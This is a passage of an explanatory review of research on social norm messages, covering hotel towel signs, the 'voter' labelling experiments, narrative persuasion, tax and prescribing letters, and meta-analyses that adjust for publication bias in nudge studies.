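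Other hotel studies were no more consistent. Bohner and Schlüter describe an experiment at an American resort by Schultz and two colleagues, in which a purely descriptive sign had no effect, with almost 400 observations per group. Signs worked only when they also mentioned that guests had expressed the importance of saving energy, and even then the sign about the same room did not work. That sign gave the actual participation rate for each room, which ranged from 33% to 92%, so some guests read that most previous guests had not taken part. In Alpine hotels, by contrast, guests used 1.05 towels a day after a sign about their room, 1.32 after an environmental appeal and 1.63 after a sign about guests in general.

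### Pooling the towel studies

Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers (2016) pooled seven studies of towel reuse and reported a *Bayes factor* of 36.89 in favour of norm messages, meaning that the data were about 37 times more probable if the messages work than if they do not. But they merged all the guests into one data set, and Carlsson, Schimmack and colleagues (2017) showed why that can mislead. Merging the first two studies gave a log odds ratio of 0.340. The third study had a smaller effect of 0.206, so adding it should have lowered the average, but the merged figure rose to 0.361. The hotels had different usual rates of reuse and had divided guests between the signs in different proportions, so merging the data mixed differences between hotels into the estimated effect of the signs.

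When Carlsson and his co-authors calculated each study's effect before averaging, the log odds ratio was 0.298 for the three studies and 0.226 for all seven. The second figure is an odds ratio of about 1.25, which would raise reuse from 40% to about 45.5%. The Bayes factor fell to between 7 and 12 if the true effect is the same in every hotel, and to below 3, which is inconclusive, if it varies somewhat. The American and German results make it hard to believe that the effect is the same everywhere. *Fixed or Random?* (2017), the original team's reply, proposes averaging over both assumptions.

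Nisa et al. (2017), in *Promoting Sustainable Hotel Guest Behavior*, searched more widely and found 13 field experiments covering 5,859 hotel stays. Norm messages had a small standardised effect of 0.25, and environmental appeals had no reliable effect. Across all types of message, small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, a sign of publication bias. Carlsson's team had found no such sign in the seven studies, but tests for bias are weak with so few. The team's estimate converts to a d of about 0.12, half that of Nisa et al. Poškus (2016), in *Using Social Norms to Encourage Sustainable Behaviour*, compared norm messages with other appeals for several kinds of green behaviour and found a d of 0.18, between the other two estimates.

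In a preregistered experiment, *Hotels re-explored*, Ekelund and Bergquist (2023) asked 2,004 people whether they would reuse their towels and found no significant effect of the appeals. Most people already intended to reuse them, so there was again little room for improvement. The experiment also measured intentions, not behaviour.

A hotel that adds a true statement of the norm to its sign can therefore expect a gain of a few percentage points, and perhaps none where most guests already cooperate. The pooled analyses compare norm messages with other messages, but do not show that "in this room" works better than "in this hotel". Which wording did better varied from study to study.

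### Becoming "a voter"

Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011) argue in *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self* that people constantly manage their self-image and look for ways to claim identities they value, such as "voter". Nouns suggest something lasting. In earlier research, people judged a preference to be stronger and more stable when they had described it as "I am a basketball fan" than as "I watch basketball a lot". Skipping an election is a small lapse if voting is something a person does, but it means giving up a flattering description of oneself if voting is a matter of *being a voter*.

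To test this, the researchers gave people ten survey questions about an upcoming election. Half the participants answered questions about being a voter and the other half about voting. The first experiment, with 34 people, measured only interest in registering, which averaged 4.4 out of 5 in the "voter" group and 3.4 in the "voting" group. The next two experiments used official records to check who had voted. The table shows these two alongside two later experiments by political scientists at Yale and elsewhere. The intervals for 2008, 2009 and 2016 are approximate, calculated from the published figures.

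| Election | People | Voted after noun | Voted after verb | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential, California | 88 | 95.5% | 81.8% | +14 (+1 to +27) |
| 2009 governor, New Jersey | 214 | 89.9% | 79.0% | +11 (+1 to +20) |
| 2014 primaries, three states | 4,468 | 30.1% | 31.1% | −1 (−4 to +2) |
| 2016 presidential, seven states | 1,678 | 75.9% | 78.5% | −3 (−7 to +1) |

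The gains of 14 and 11 points were surprisingly large for a change of a few words. Volunteers who telephone people and urge them to vote raise turnout by about three points on average. But the 14-point gain in 2008 was a difference of only six voters, with 42 of 44 people voting in one group and 36 of 44 in the other.

In the 2014 experiment reported in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016), callers asked registered voters the same ten questions in the four days before primary elections in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. The noun wording did not increase turnout overall, among regular voters or in competitive districts. It did lead people to answer more favourably about voting on seven of the ten questions, so respondents evidently took in the difference in wording.

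Of the other people in the experiment, some answered a question about trips to the grocery store, and some got a short reminder of the election date that said many citizens of their state were expected to vote. Compared with the grocery question, the noun survey raised turnout by 0.9 percentage points and the verb survey by 1.3, but neither effect was significant. The reminder, which contains a descriptive norm, raised turnout by a significant 2.1 points. The gap between the reminder and the two surveys was not significant, so this does not prove that the norm works better than the label, but the reminder was much shorter and cheaper.

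### The dispute over the noun

Bryan and two of his co-authors replied that the 2014 experiment had tested the idea in elections where it shouldn't be expected to work. Nearly half of the primaries were uncontested, and fewer than 10% were competitive enough to attract much public attention. When they asked people to imagine either a dull primary or a close race for governor, people cared much more about being a voter in the close race. Gerber and his co-authors had anticipated part of this objection. Reminders to vote usually have larger effects in quiet elections, because in busy ones campaigns have already reached everyone. The original effect was also about as large in New Jersey, where 47% of registered voters voted, as in California, where 79% did.

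Gerber's team reported no difference between noun and verb wording in a second large experiment, held during the 2015 races for governor in Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi and for mayor of Houston. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the original finding had replicated. They objected, among other things, that the survey ran from three days before the election until the polls closed, whereas the original ran only on the day before and early on election morning, when the motivation is fresh and there is still time to vote.

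Psychologists have learned to distrust researchers who try many analyses until one gives a significant result. Bryan and his co-authors point out that replicators can also choose among many analyses, but have the reverse incentive, because a failure to replicate a famous finding attracts more notice than a success. They used methods meant to limit the influence of such choices, including one that runs a large set of defensible analyses instead of a single favoured one. The journal has since published a correction to their paper.

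Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, then addressed most of the objections in a single experiment. They preregistered their analysis plan and used an internet survey, as the original study had, which they ran the day before the 2016 presidential election. Turnout was 75.9% with the noun, 78.5% with the verb and 77.8% among people who had answered questions about shopping. In the competitive states of Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania, where the noun should have worked best, its lead was 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9.

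The paper claims to exclude gains of 11 to 14 points, but it bases this on a one-sided confidence interval with no upper limit, which cannot exclude them. The usual two-sided interval, from about −7 to +1, does. Some participants may also have voted before they saw the survey, so its wording could not have influenced them. But even if half of them had, an effect of 11 points would shrink to 5.5, which is still outside the two-sided interval. Ohio alone showed a significant gain of 10.7 points, while California showed a loss of 9.8. One significant gain among seven states is unsurprising, and Ohio's was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and past voting.

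Chance and small samples probably explain most of the original finding. Because turnout was so high, the noun had to raise voting by about 13 percentage points to reach significance in the sample of 88 people, and by about 10 points in the sample of 214. The published gains were just above those thresholds, at 14 and 11 points. If the true effect were one or two points, a study of this size could find a significant result only by overestimating the effect many times over.

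Labels may still work in narrower conditions. In National Geographic's *The power of nouns*, Bryan explains that the noun must name an identity people want, and that "energy saver" and "environmentalist" are not desirable enough. Yet the German participants who rated their identities for the towel study gave "environmentally concerned person" 5.16 out of 7. This rating is compatible with Bryan's explanation, because an identity can be important to people without its label being attractive, but a designer would have trouble telling in advance which labels are attractive enough. The same uncertainty now applies to AI models, since researchers have instructed some of them to use identity labelling.

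### Being absorbed in a story

Stories seem to persuade differently, mainly by changing how people process a message. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave the standard account in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They describe *narrative transportation*, a state in which a story absorbs readers' attention, imagination and feelings, and they notice less of their surroundings. Absorbed readers have little capacity or desire to argue with the content. The events also come to resemble personal experience, which people trust more than argument. Readers keep some of the beliefs the story implied after they finish it.

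In one set of experiments, people read about a small girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. Readers who reported being more absorbed held beliefs more in line with the story, for example about the danger of such attacks, and noticed fewer passages that seemed false. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made little difference. But much of this evidence is correlational. People who already worry about violence may be more easily absorbed by a violent story, so their beliefs may be partly causing the absorption.

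*Identification* concerns a character instead of the story as a whole. In the media scholar Jonathan Cohen's 2001 account, people who identify with a character stop observing from outside and take on that character's goals, feelings and point of view. This is different from liking a character or noticing a resemblance. Anneke de Graaf and colleagues tested this in 2012 by giving readers the same events from the viewpoint of one of two characters who disagreed. Readers identified more with the character whose viewpoint they had followed, and their attitudes moved towards that character's side.

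There is little good evidence that people identify more with a storyteller who resembles them, though designers usually assume they do. In 2018, Cohen and two colleagues varied whether a character matched readers in characteristics such as gender and nationality, and matching did not increase identification. But De Graaf found in 2014 that students who read about a cancer patient with living arrangements like their own related the story more to themselves and, as a result, saw a greater risk. The resemblance that matters may be the kind that bears on the decision. For a health worker, it might help if the teller has the same job, supervisor and shortage of vaccine, but being the same age helps little.

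### Stories against statistics

Whether stories persuade depends on what they are compared with. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) pooled experiments that compared people exposed to a story with people who were not. Simone Zebregs and colleagues (2015) pooled health studies that compared stories with statistical evidence for the same claim, which is closer to the choice a designer faces. The table gives Braddock and Dillard's correlations as d values.

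| Outcome | Story against no story | Story against statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | r = 0.17, d ≈ 0.35 (37 comparisons) | Statistics stronger |
| Attitudes | r = 0.19, d ≈ 0.39 (40 comparisons) | Statistics stronger |
| Intentions | r = 0.17, d ≈ 0.35 (28 comparisons) | Story stronger |
| Behaviour | r = 0.23, d ≈ 0.47 (5 comparisons) | Not analysed |

Zebregs and her colleagues explain the split by the type of response. A belief such as "this vaccine prevents tuberculosis" is a judgement about facts, so numbers are good evidence for it. An intention also depends on feelings about the action, which a story can rouse. A campaign could therefore use statistics to convince people and a story to prompt them to act. Stories appear to do best on behaviour, but that result comes from only five comparisons with fewer than 1,000 people in total, and none of them shows that a story changes behaviour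 more than a statistic does.

Traci Freling and colleagues (2020) also found, across many experiments, that statistics influenced people more than anecdotes when the subject did not engage their emotions, but that anecdotes had more influence for severe threats, health problems and decisions that affected the readers themselves. These are roughly the conditions in which public-health campaigns operate, and they are also where an unrepresentative anecdote can do the most harm.

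### When a story acts as a norm

A story about a baby who caught tuberculosis makes a known risk vivid, but it doesn't tell the listener what other parents do, and it should work equally well with a narrator from another country. A story becomes a norm appeal when the listener generalises from the teller to the group, reasoning that she is one of us and she gives the vaccine at birth, so that is what we do. The listener must therefore see the teller as typical of the listener's own reference group. If the story also includes other people's reactions, such as a supervisor's praise or a neighbour's disapproval, it conveys an injunctive norm as well.

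One person's behaviour is slight evidence about a group. Suppose a health worker has watched ten colleagues, four of whom give the vaccine at birth, and so estimates that 40% of all her colleagues do. One more example raises her estimate to 5 in 11, or about 45%. If she had watched a hundred colleagues and forty gave it, one more example would raise her estimate only to 41 in 101, which is less than 41%. An example picked by a campaign should raise it even less, because a campaign can find one suitable colleague whether the true share is 5% or 95%. People who treat a chosen story as a random sample will therefore overestimate how common the behaviour is.

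A story can also signal that the behaviour it promotes is not the norm. "Radhika was the first in her block to give BCG at birth" may inspire some listeners, but it implies that nobody else was doing it. The peer's story in the Rajasthan study did not suggest that Radhika was unusual.

To find out which process is at work, researchers could tell the same story with a colleague or an outsider as narrator, then ask listeners what share of their colleagues behave as the narrator does. If the colleague's version works better and raises that estimate, the story is probably acting as a norm. If both versions work equally well and the estimate stays the same, the story has only made the information vivid. If the colleague's version works better without changing the estimate, that would suggest another cause, such as trust in the narrator or a closer fit with the listener's circumstances.

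## How large are the effects of norm messages outside the laboratory?

Studies of hotel signs reach a few hundred guests, too few to measure a small effect well. Energy companies, tax offices and health services have sent norm messages to thousands of people, and in some cases hundreds of thousands, so their results are far more precise. But few of those messages contained only a norm. Several also compared the reader's own record with other people's, and some made clear that someone was monitoring the reader.

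### Energy reports and tax letters

The American company Opower soon built a business on putting smiling faces next to households' electricity use. It worked with utilities to post customers reports that compared their use with that of about 100 neighbours in similar homes, rated them "Great", "Good" or "Below average", and suggested ways to save energy. The economist Hunt Allcott (2011) analysed randomised trials of these reports with about 600,000 households. The reports cut electricity use by 2% on average. The tenth of households that had used the most cut their use by about 6%, while the tenth that had used the least hardly changed theirs, so there was no boomerang effect among low users.

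Allcott (2015) analysed 111 trials of home energy reports, covering 8.6 million households, and found that the first ten had overstated the effect. Utilities in areas with many environmentalists tended to sign up early, and their customers responded more. Early results can therefore exaggerate an effect even when nobody withholds disappointing trials. The trials compared households that received the full report with households that received none, so they cannot show how much of the saving came from the comparison with neighbours, the tips, or simply a regular reminder about electricity.

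Tests of British tax letters came closer to isolating the effect of the norm. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues (2017) worked with the UK tax authority on reminders to about 100,000 people who had not paid on time. Adding a sentence about nine out of ten people paying on time raised the share who paid within 23 days by about one percentage point, and specifying "in the UK" raised it by about two. The gain was about five points when the letter also told readers they were among the very small minority who had not yet paid. That addition is personal feedback from an office with the power to fine people, so it is hard to rule out Mongin and Cozic's suspicion that taxpayers read such lines as a veiled warning.

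### Letters to doctors

In 2014 England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to general practices whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top fifth for their area, telling them that 80% of local practices prescribed fewer antibiotics per head. Hallsworth and colleagues (2016) tested the letter in a trial of 1,581 practices. Over six months, practices that received it prescribed 3.3% fewer antibiotic items than those that did not. Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, convert this difference to an effect size of d = 0.19.

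A later letter went to English practices whose prescribing was *rising*. It told them that 80% of practices had reduced or stabilised their prescribing, and that theirs was among the minority whose prescribing had risen by more than 4%. After a year, prescribing was no different in the 448 practices that received the letter than in the 472 that did not (d = 0.00). Perhaps doctors took it less seriously because a practice can raise its prescribing by 4% and still prescribe little, but the trial did not test this. The first letter's result would not have predicted this one, although the two letters look much alike.

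The strongest result of this kind came from the United States, where Adam Sacarny and colleagues (2018) wrote to about 5,000 doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of the antipsychotic quetiapine. Half received letters saying that they prescribed more than their peers and that Medicare, the public insurer that pays for the drug, was reviewing their prescribing. The other half received a letter on an unrelated subject. The warned doctors prescribed about 11% less quetiapine than the others over nine months, an effect that Papakonstantinou's team gives as d = 0.34. The warning letter combined a norm with personal feedback and open surveillance.

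### Telling people that their neighbours will know

Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer (2008) tested the effects of different levels of surveillance in a mailing experiment with about 180,000 households before Michigan's August 2006 primary election. They sent each of four mailings to about 20,000 households, and all four urged people to do their civic duty and vote.

| Mailing | What it added to the appeal to duty | Turnout |
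|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.7% |
| Civic duty | Nothing | 31.5% |
| "You are being studied" | Researchers would check public records to see who voted | 32.2% |
| Household's record | A list of which household members had voted before, with an updated list to follow after the election | 34.5% |
| Neighbours' records | The same list, with the neighbours named on it too | 37.8% |

The last mailing raised turnout by 8.1 points, more than four times the gain from the appeal to duty alone. It did not claim that most people vote, though people often cite it as a success for social norms. At this level of turnout, many lists must have shown neighbours who had not voted. The mailing worked by letting others who would presumably disapprove of not voting see whether people had voted, so it relied on a norm that readers already accepted. The reminder in the 2014 primaries did say that many citizens were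 expected to vote, and it raised turnout by about a quarter as much.

### Eighty-nine studies of health messages

Famous trials are a biased sample, because trials often become famous for finding an effect. Papakonstantinou and colleagues searched for every randomised trial of norm messages about health among people aged 16 and over in developed countries. They found 110 papers, of which 60 had enough data to pool. Those 60 papers covered 89 studies and 85,759 participants. The messages were about diet, screening, vaccination, alcohol, prescribing, exercise and other subjects.

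The average effect of norm messages was d = 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.19. Adjusting for publication bias reduced it to 0.01, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.09. If half the people who get no message go for screening, the odds-ratio conversion implies that a d of 0.14 would raise that to about 56%, a d of 0.01 to about 50.5%, and the top of the adjusted interval to about 54%. If only 10% went without a message, a d of 0.14 would raise that to 12.5% and a d of 0.01 to 10.2%.

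### How the adjustment works

As the voter experiments illustrated, a small study of a weak message reaches significance only when chance exaggerates the effect. If journals prefer significant results, or researchers do not write up the others, the published average will be too high. To demonstrate this, Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, simulated 300 studies with a true average effect of 0.30. They randomly discarded about half of the studies with non-significant or negative results, and the average of the remaining 182 rose to 0.36. Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report bigger effects than large ones, failed to detect that 118 studies were missing.

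The health study's method, *robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (RoBMA), corrects for this in two ways. The first is a *selection model*, which estimates how much less likely null or negative results are to be published than positive ones. If the pattern of results implies that half the null results are missing, the model counts each published null result roughly twice. In the simulation, a model of this kind brought the average back down from 0.36 to 0.31.

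The second way uses the relation between a study's size and its result. Suppose small trials, with a standard error of 0.30, average an effect of 0.50. Medium-sized trials, with a standard error of 0.15, average 0.26, and large trials, with a standard error of 0.05, average 0.10. A straight line through these points reaches 0.02 where the standard error is zero, so 0.02 is the estimated effect for a perfectly precise trial.

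RoBMA runs many versions of both corrections, along with versions that assume no publication bias, and averages them, giving more weight to those that predict the data better. Some versions assume that the average effect is exactly zero, which is why the interval for health messages starts at 0.00. For example, if those versions had 90% of the weight and the rest gave an effect of 0.10, the average would be 0.01.

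Papakonstantinou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.11 in a notation where values below 1 are evidence for an effect, but they describe it as "strong" evidence of no effect in one place and "moderate" evidence in another. They may have inverted the ratio, so the estimates and their intervals are a safer guide.

RoBMA often greatly weakens the evidence for an effect, but many findings survive it. When *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* applied the method across psychology, the median probability that an effect exists fell from 0.97 to 0.53. For 39.2% of the meta-analyses, however, the probability moved by no more than 0.05.

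### What the health study leaves open

Of the 89 studies, 79 tested descriptive messages, four tested injunctive ones and six combined the two. The near-zero average therefore mainly reflects descriptive messages and is weak evidence about messages that report approval. The researchers also left out studies of drinking and cannabis use among students, where the approach began, because there were so many that they would have outweighed the rest.

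Only 10 studies measured what people believed the norm to be before they saw the message, and only 17 checked that people had noticed or understood it. A null result could therefore mean that norms don't influence the behaviour, or that people missed the message or already believed it.

The unadjusted average rose to 0.19 when the researchers kept only the studies with a low risk of bias. Publication bias could still inflate this figure, because risk of bias concerns how a team ran and reported its trial, and even a well-run trial may be published only because its result was positive. The researchers did not report an average adjusted for publication bias for this subset, so it is unclear whether better studies find larger effects.

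The results also varied widely, from d = −0.43 to 1.19, and chance cannot explain all of this variation. This is easiest to see in large trials, where chance affects results much less. The table below covers the 17 of the 89 results with a standard error of 0.05 or less, divided by whether the message compared the recipient's own record with other people's.

| Message | Results (d) | Average |
|---|---|---|
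| Compared the reader's own record with others' (7 results) | 0.03, 0.03, 0.10, 0.11, 0.19, 0.34, 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Cited only what others do or approve of (10 results) | −0.07, −0.05, −0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.18 | 0.005 |

By this count, telling people that most others do something had almost no effect in the large trials, and comparing them personally with their peers had a modest one. This difference is suggestive at best, because several results come from the same trial and campaigns that use peer comparison often pick out extreme cases, such as heavy prescribers, who have more room to change. The table also omits two English letters that failed to reduce prescribing, only because their standard errors were 0.07 and 0.08. Papakonstantinou and colleagues tested the same distinction across all 89 studies and found no reliable difference between types of message.

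### Social comparison beyond health

Hoppen, Cuno and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials examining social comparison*, pooled 79 trials with 1.36 million participants on climate-related behaviour, health, performance and use of services. Social comparison had an effect of 0.17 (Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as d) compared with no treatment, and 0.23 compared with other treatments such as feedback on the person's own behaviour. It is odd that the effect was larger compared with other treatments than with none, although the two sets of trials differed in subject and participants. In most of the trials, people also received other help, usually feedback on how their own behaviour had changed over time.

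Hoppen and colleagues thought publication bias was unlikely in the comparison with no treatment, because Egger's test showed no sign of it. Bartoš and Schimmack plotted the same 37 trials and found a sharp break at zero, with far fewer negative results than a smooth distribution would contain. Egger's test is poor at detecting this pattern, because whether a trial is published seems to depend on the direction of its result. After adjustment for this bias, the average effect was −0.008, with an interval from −0.174 to 0.059.

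In *On the role of different publication bias adjustment methods in meta-analysis*, Hoppen's team replied that RoBMA is not clearly better than the method they had used, and objected to how their critics had applied it. The first point has some merit, since every correction depends on assumptions about unseen results. But the break at zero is visible before any correction, so the evidence for some bias does not depend on RoBMA.

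### Climate, towels and meat

Estimates of effects on environmental behaviour have shrunk in the same way. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 results from 91 field studies that Claudia Nisa and colleagues had pooled in 2019. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in harmful behaviour fell from d = 0.093 to 0.000. It fell from 0.077 to 0.008 for the 32 results on social comparison, and from 0.168 to 0.023 for the 18 results on hotel towels, which include norm signs among other appeals.

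This conclusion depends heavily on one model, which received nearly all the weight and fits a line relating effect size to study size. When Hardaker and colleagues left out models of that type and used only selection models, the average effect was 0.064, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.177, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether there was any effect. Models that fit such a line treat any tendency for small trials to show larger effects as bias. But the effects in small trials may really be larger, for example because researchers can visit 50 households in person but can only write to 50,000.

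Evidence on eating less meat is thinner. Seven results in the climate data averaged 0.239 before adjustment and 0.023 after it. Regression to the Meat's *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions* covers four papers that tested messages about a growing trend and found small, mostly null effects. In one, Aldoh, Sparks and Harris (2024) told people in the UK that 33% of British people were taking steps to eat less meat, a figure that had risen every year for five years. This message did no better than one without the trend, either on immediate attitudes and intentions or on what people said they ate a week later. Picard and Banerjee's menu experiment had more encouraging results but lacked that comparison.

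The effects also fade. Mehic (2026), in *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, found significant effects of environmental nudges up to 60 days after the intervention and more mixed results later. Repeating the messages seems to slow the decline. Allcott and Rogers (2014) found that when households stopped receiving energy reports after two years, their energy savings shrank by only 10% to 20% a year.

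### The dispute over nudges

Norm messages are part of a wider dispute about how well nudges work. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 400 results and found an average d of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reduced that average to 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Despite the paper's title, the data supported an average effect and no average effect almost equally. The evidence against an average effect was clearer for nudges that give people information, the category in which Mertens's team had put norm messages. The average for that category fell from 0.25 to 0.00.

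Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections for bias and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08, but they put more emphasis on how much the effects varied. If bias was severe, 95% of the effects would lie within about 1.00 of an average of 0.08, a range that includes very large benefits and very large harms. In *Signal vs. Noise* (2025), blogger Luděk Stehlík reports that a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses found a small positive average that became indistinguishable from zero after correction.

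Some of the original meta-analysis's estimate of 0.43 came from how the team had chosen and measured results. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes a trial in which text message reminders had no overall effect on sleep. The meta-analysis included only the significant result for the 20 white participants, with a d of 1.18. In another case, diners who received larger portions ate more, with an implausible d of 3.08. Everyone who cleaned their plate had the same score, so the difference between groups was divided by very little variation. Measuring the calories eaten in the whole meal gave a d of about 0.80.

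These last figures come from *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, Replication Index. The post mainly defends nudging against the corrections. RoBMA and similar methods assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91% of the published effects are positive, a curve centred on zero implies many unpublished harmful nudges. The data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well and hardly any did harm.

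That objection is good, but the post's alternative figure is less useful. It is the average of the *positive* true effects, estimated at 0.26 under RoBMA. If true effects followed a bell curve centred on zero, with the standard deviation of about 0.3 estimated under RoBMA, nudges would harm as often as they helped, yet the positive effects would still average about 0.24. A designer who doesn't know in advance whether a new message will have a positive effect cannot count on that gain.

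Another way to avoid publication bias is to draw on a complete record of trials, including the failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained every trial run by two large government "nudge units" in the United States and analysed 126 of them, with 23 million participants. These nudges raised the target behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, or 8.0% over the control groups. In a sample of trials from academic journals, the gain was 8.7 points, or 33.4%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, so it would usually have missed a true effect of 1.4 points. Most of the remaining gap reflects differences in the nudges.

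The 1.4 points may still be a little high, because researchers can choose which outcomes to report even when the list of trials is complete. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) found that the best-fitting model of the nudge-unit data assumed some negative results were missing, though a model without that assumption received a quarter of the weight. Of 32 published analysis plans from one of the units, 28 did not specify a sample size. The 1.4-point figure also covers simplified letters, reminders and other nudges as well as norm messages, so it is a benchmark for norm messages rather than an estimate of their effect.

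| What the researchers pooled | Average d before adjustment | Average d after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm messages about health (Papakonstantinou and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.09) |
| Social comparison against no treatment (Hoppen and colleagues; adjusted by Bartoš and Schimmack) | 0.17 | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.06) |
| Social comparison and the climate (Hardaker and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.16) |
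| Hotel towels, all appeals (Hardaker and colleagues) | 0.17 | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.23) |
| Nudges that give information (Maier and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| All nudges (Maier and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |

Positive numbers mean change in the intended direction. The rows are not independent, because the same trials can appear in more than one row and František Bartoš contributed to the method or the analysis behind all the adjusted figures.

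### Why a precise trial and a near-zero average can both be right

Part of the conflict is a matter of units. Household electricity use varies widely. If its standard deviation is 60% of the average, a 2% saving is a d of 0.02 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.03. That is well inside the adjusted interval for health messages and close to the unadjusted 0.028 that Hardaker and colleagues report for climate studies with more than 500 people per group. They calculate that a trial needs at least 40,100 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. Opower's trials had enough households, but most studies of norm messages have had a few hundred people. A real effect that is worth having across millions of homes can therefore round to zero in a meta-analysis.

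This does not explain the effects of the prescribing letters or the neighbours mailing, which were about 0.2 to 0.3. They are outside the interval of 0.00 to 0.09, but that interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, and individual messages can differ from the average by much more. Papakonstantinou and colleagues estimate that true effects have a standard deviation of 0.17 even after adjustment. If these effects are normally distributed around 0.01, about one message in eight has an effect above 0.2.

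The same curve implies that about a quarter of messages have an effect below −0.1, but the large trials do not show this. Of the 17 precise results, six were 0.10 or higher and none was below −0.07. This pattern looks closer to Schimmack's account, in which most messages do almost nothing and a minority work, than to one in which benefits and harms cancel out. Unpublished large trials with harmful results could still change this conclusion.

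The successful trials also had features that most norm messages lack. The tax office, the Chief Medical Officer and Medicare wrote to people they already knew to be out of line with the norm, cited each reader's own record and had some authority over them. A poster with the line "most people wash their hands" has none of these features and is closer to the average study, so the average effect is a better forecast for it. Testing that forecast would take about 12,000 people in each group, enough to reliably detect the nudge units' gain of 1.4 percentage points over the 17% or so of people who acted without a nudge.

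## How did norm appeals become a tool of nudging and of software design?

The letters to taxpayers and doctors applied ideas that psychologists had tested in car parks and hotels. Officials learned many of those ideas from short checklists that simplified the research and sometimes misstated it. Software designers drew on the same psychology, but they could do more than show users what other people do, because a computer can also respond to users a little as a person would.

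### Social proof and the two routes of persuasion

Cialdini first sorted persuasion techniques into six principles. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), a study of persuasion by language models, lists them as commitment and consistency, reciprocity, scarcity, liking, authority and social proof. A persuader uses social proof by showing that many others, or people the listener admires, have already agreed. Cialdini later added a seventh principle, unity, which is the influence of a shared identity. Descriptive norms therefore fall under social proof and identity appeals under unity, but peer approval has no principle of its own. This may be one reason why so few of the messages researchers have tested cite approval.

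Social proof can work on people who barely think about a message. In the *elaboration likelihood model*, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, persuasion takes one of two routes. People take the central route when they are willing and able to weigh the arguments. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as an attractive speaker or signs that others agree. For example, an employee choosing a pension fund might compare the charges of several funds or pick the one that most of her colleagues chose. According to Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, attitudes formed by the peripheral route tend to be more temporary. The related *heuristic-systematic model* includes a rule of thumb for norms ("If others agree, it must be good") and allows people to use such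 rules while also weighing the arguments.

Supporters of the *unimodel* reject the division. They hold that people reason in only one way, and that other people's choices are evidence just as arguments are. A doctor who reads that 80% of local practices prescribe fewer antibiotics may copy them without much thought, or may reason that so many practices would not prescribe less if it harmed their patients. Whether a norm message is a cue or an argument therefore depends partly on the reader. A reader who treats the figure as evidence is more likely to ask where it came from.

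### Norms in the policy checklists

This research reached British officials through *MINDSPACE* (Dolan, Hallsworth and colleagues, 2010), a report that the Cabinet Office commissioned from the Institute for Government, a think tank. Michael Hallsworth later led the trials of tax and prescribing letters. The report's title is a mnemonic for nine influences on behaviour: messenger, incentives, norms, defaults, salience, priming, affect, commitments and ego. Dolan and colleagues distinguish using facts to change people's minds from changing the context in which they act. They class norms as a mainly automatic influence, which Mongin and Cozic later questioned.

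The chapter on norms advises officials to publicise a desirable norm, relate it to the audience, consider social networks, repeat the message, and take care with undesirable norms. It illustrates the first point with a US seat-belt campaign. In a survey, 85% of respondents wore seat belts but thought that only 60% of other adults did. After the campaign publicised the true figure, more people said they wore seat belts.

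Two of the examples are less accurate. The report presents the hotel signs as a single series in which towel reuse rises as the wording becomes more specific to the guest, but the figure for the sign about the guest's own room comes from a separate experiment. The report also states that one sign in the Petrified Forest increased theft by 7.92% and another by 1.67%, but these figures are the percentages of marked pieces of wood that visitors took. Dolan and colleagues remark that few policymakers have read the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's original work, and officials probably did not check Cialdini's studies either.

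*MINDSPACE* helped make the case for setting up the Behavioural Insights Team inside the British government. In 2014 the team published a shorter checklist, *EAST*, which advises officials to make a behaviour easy, attractive, social and timely. "Make it social" includes showing that most people already do the right thing. The revised edition, from about a decade later, has many more cautions, including that a norm message can backfire if readers dislike the group it cites and that the evidence on citing growing trends is mixed.

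The revised edition also includes an exception to the rule against advertising bad norms. Wikipedia found that donations rose when it stressed how few readers donate. If most people already support a shared resource, others may feel free to leave it to them. A designer therefore needs to know whether people see a behaviour as a standard to meet or a job that somebody needs to do.

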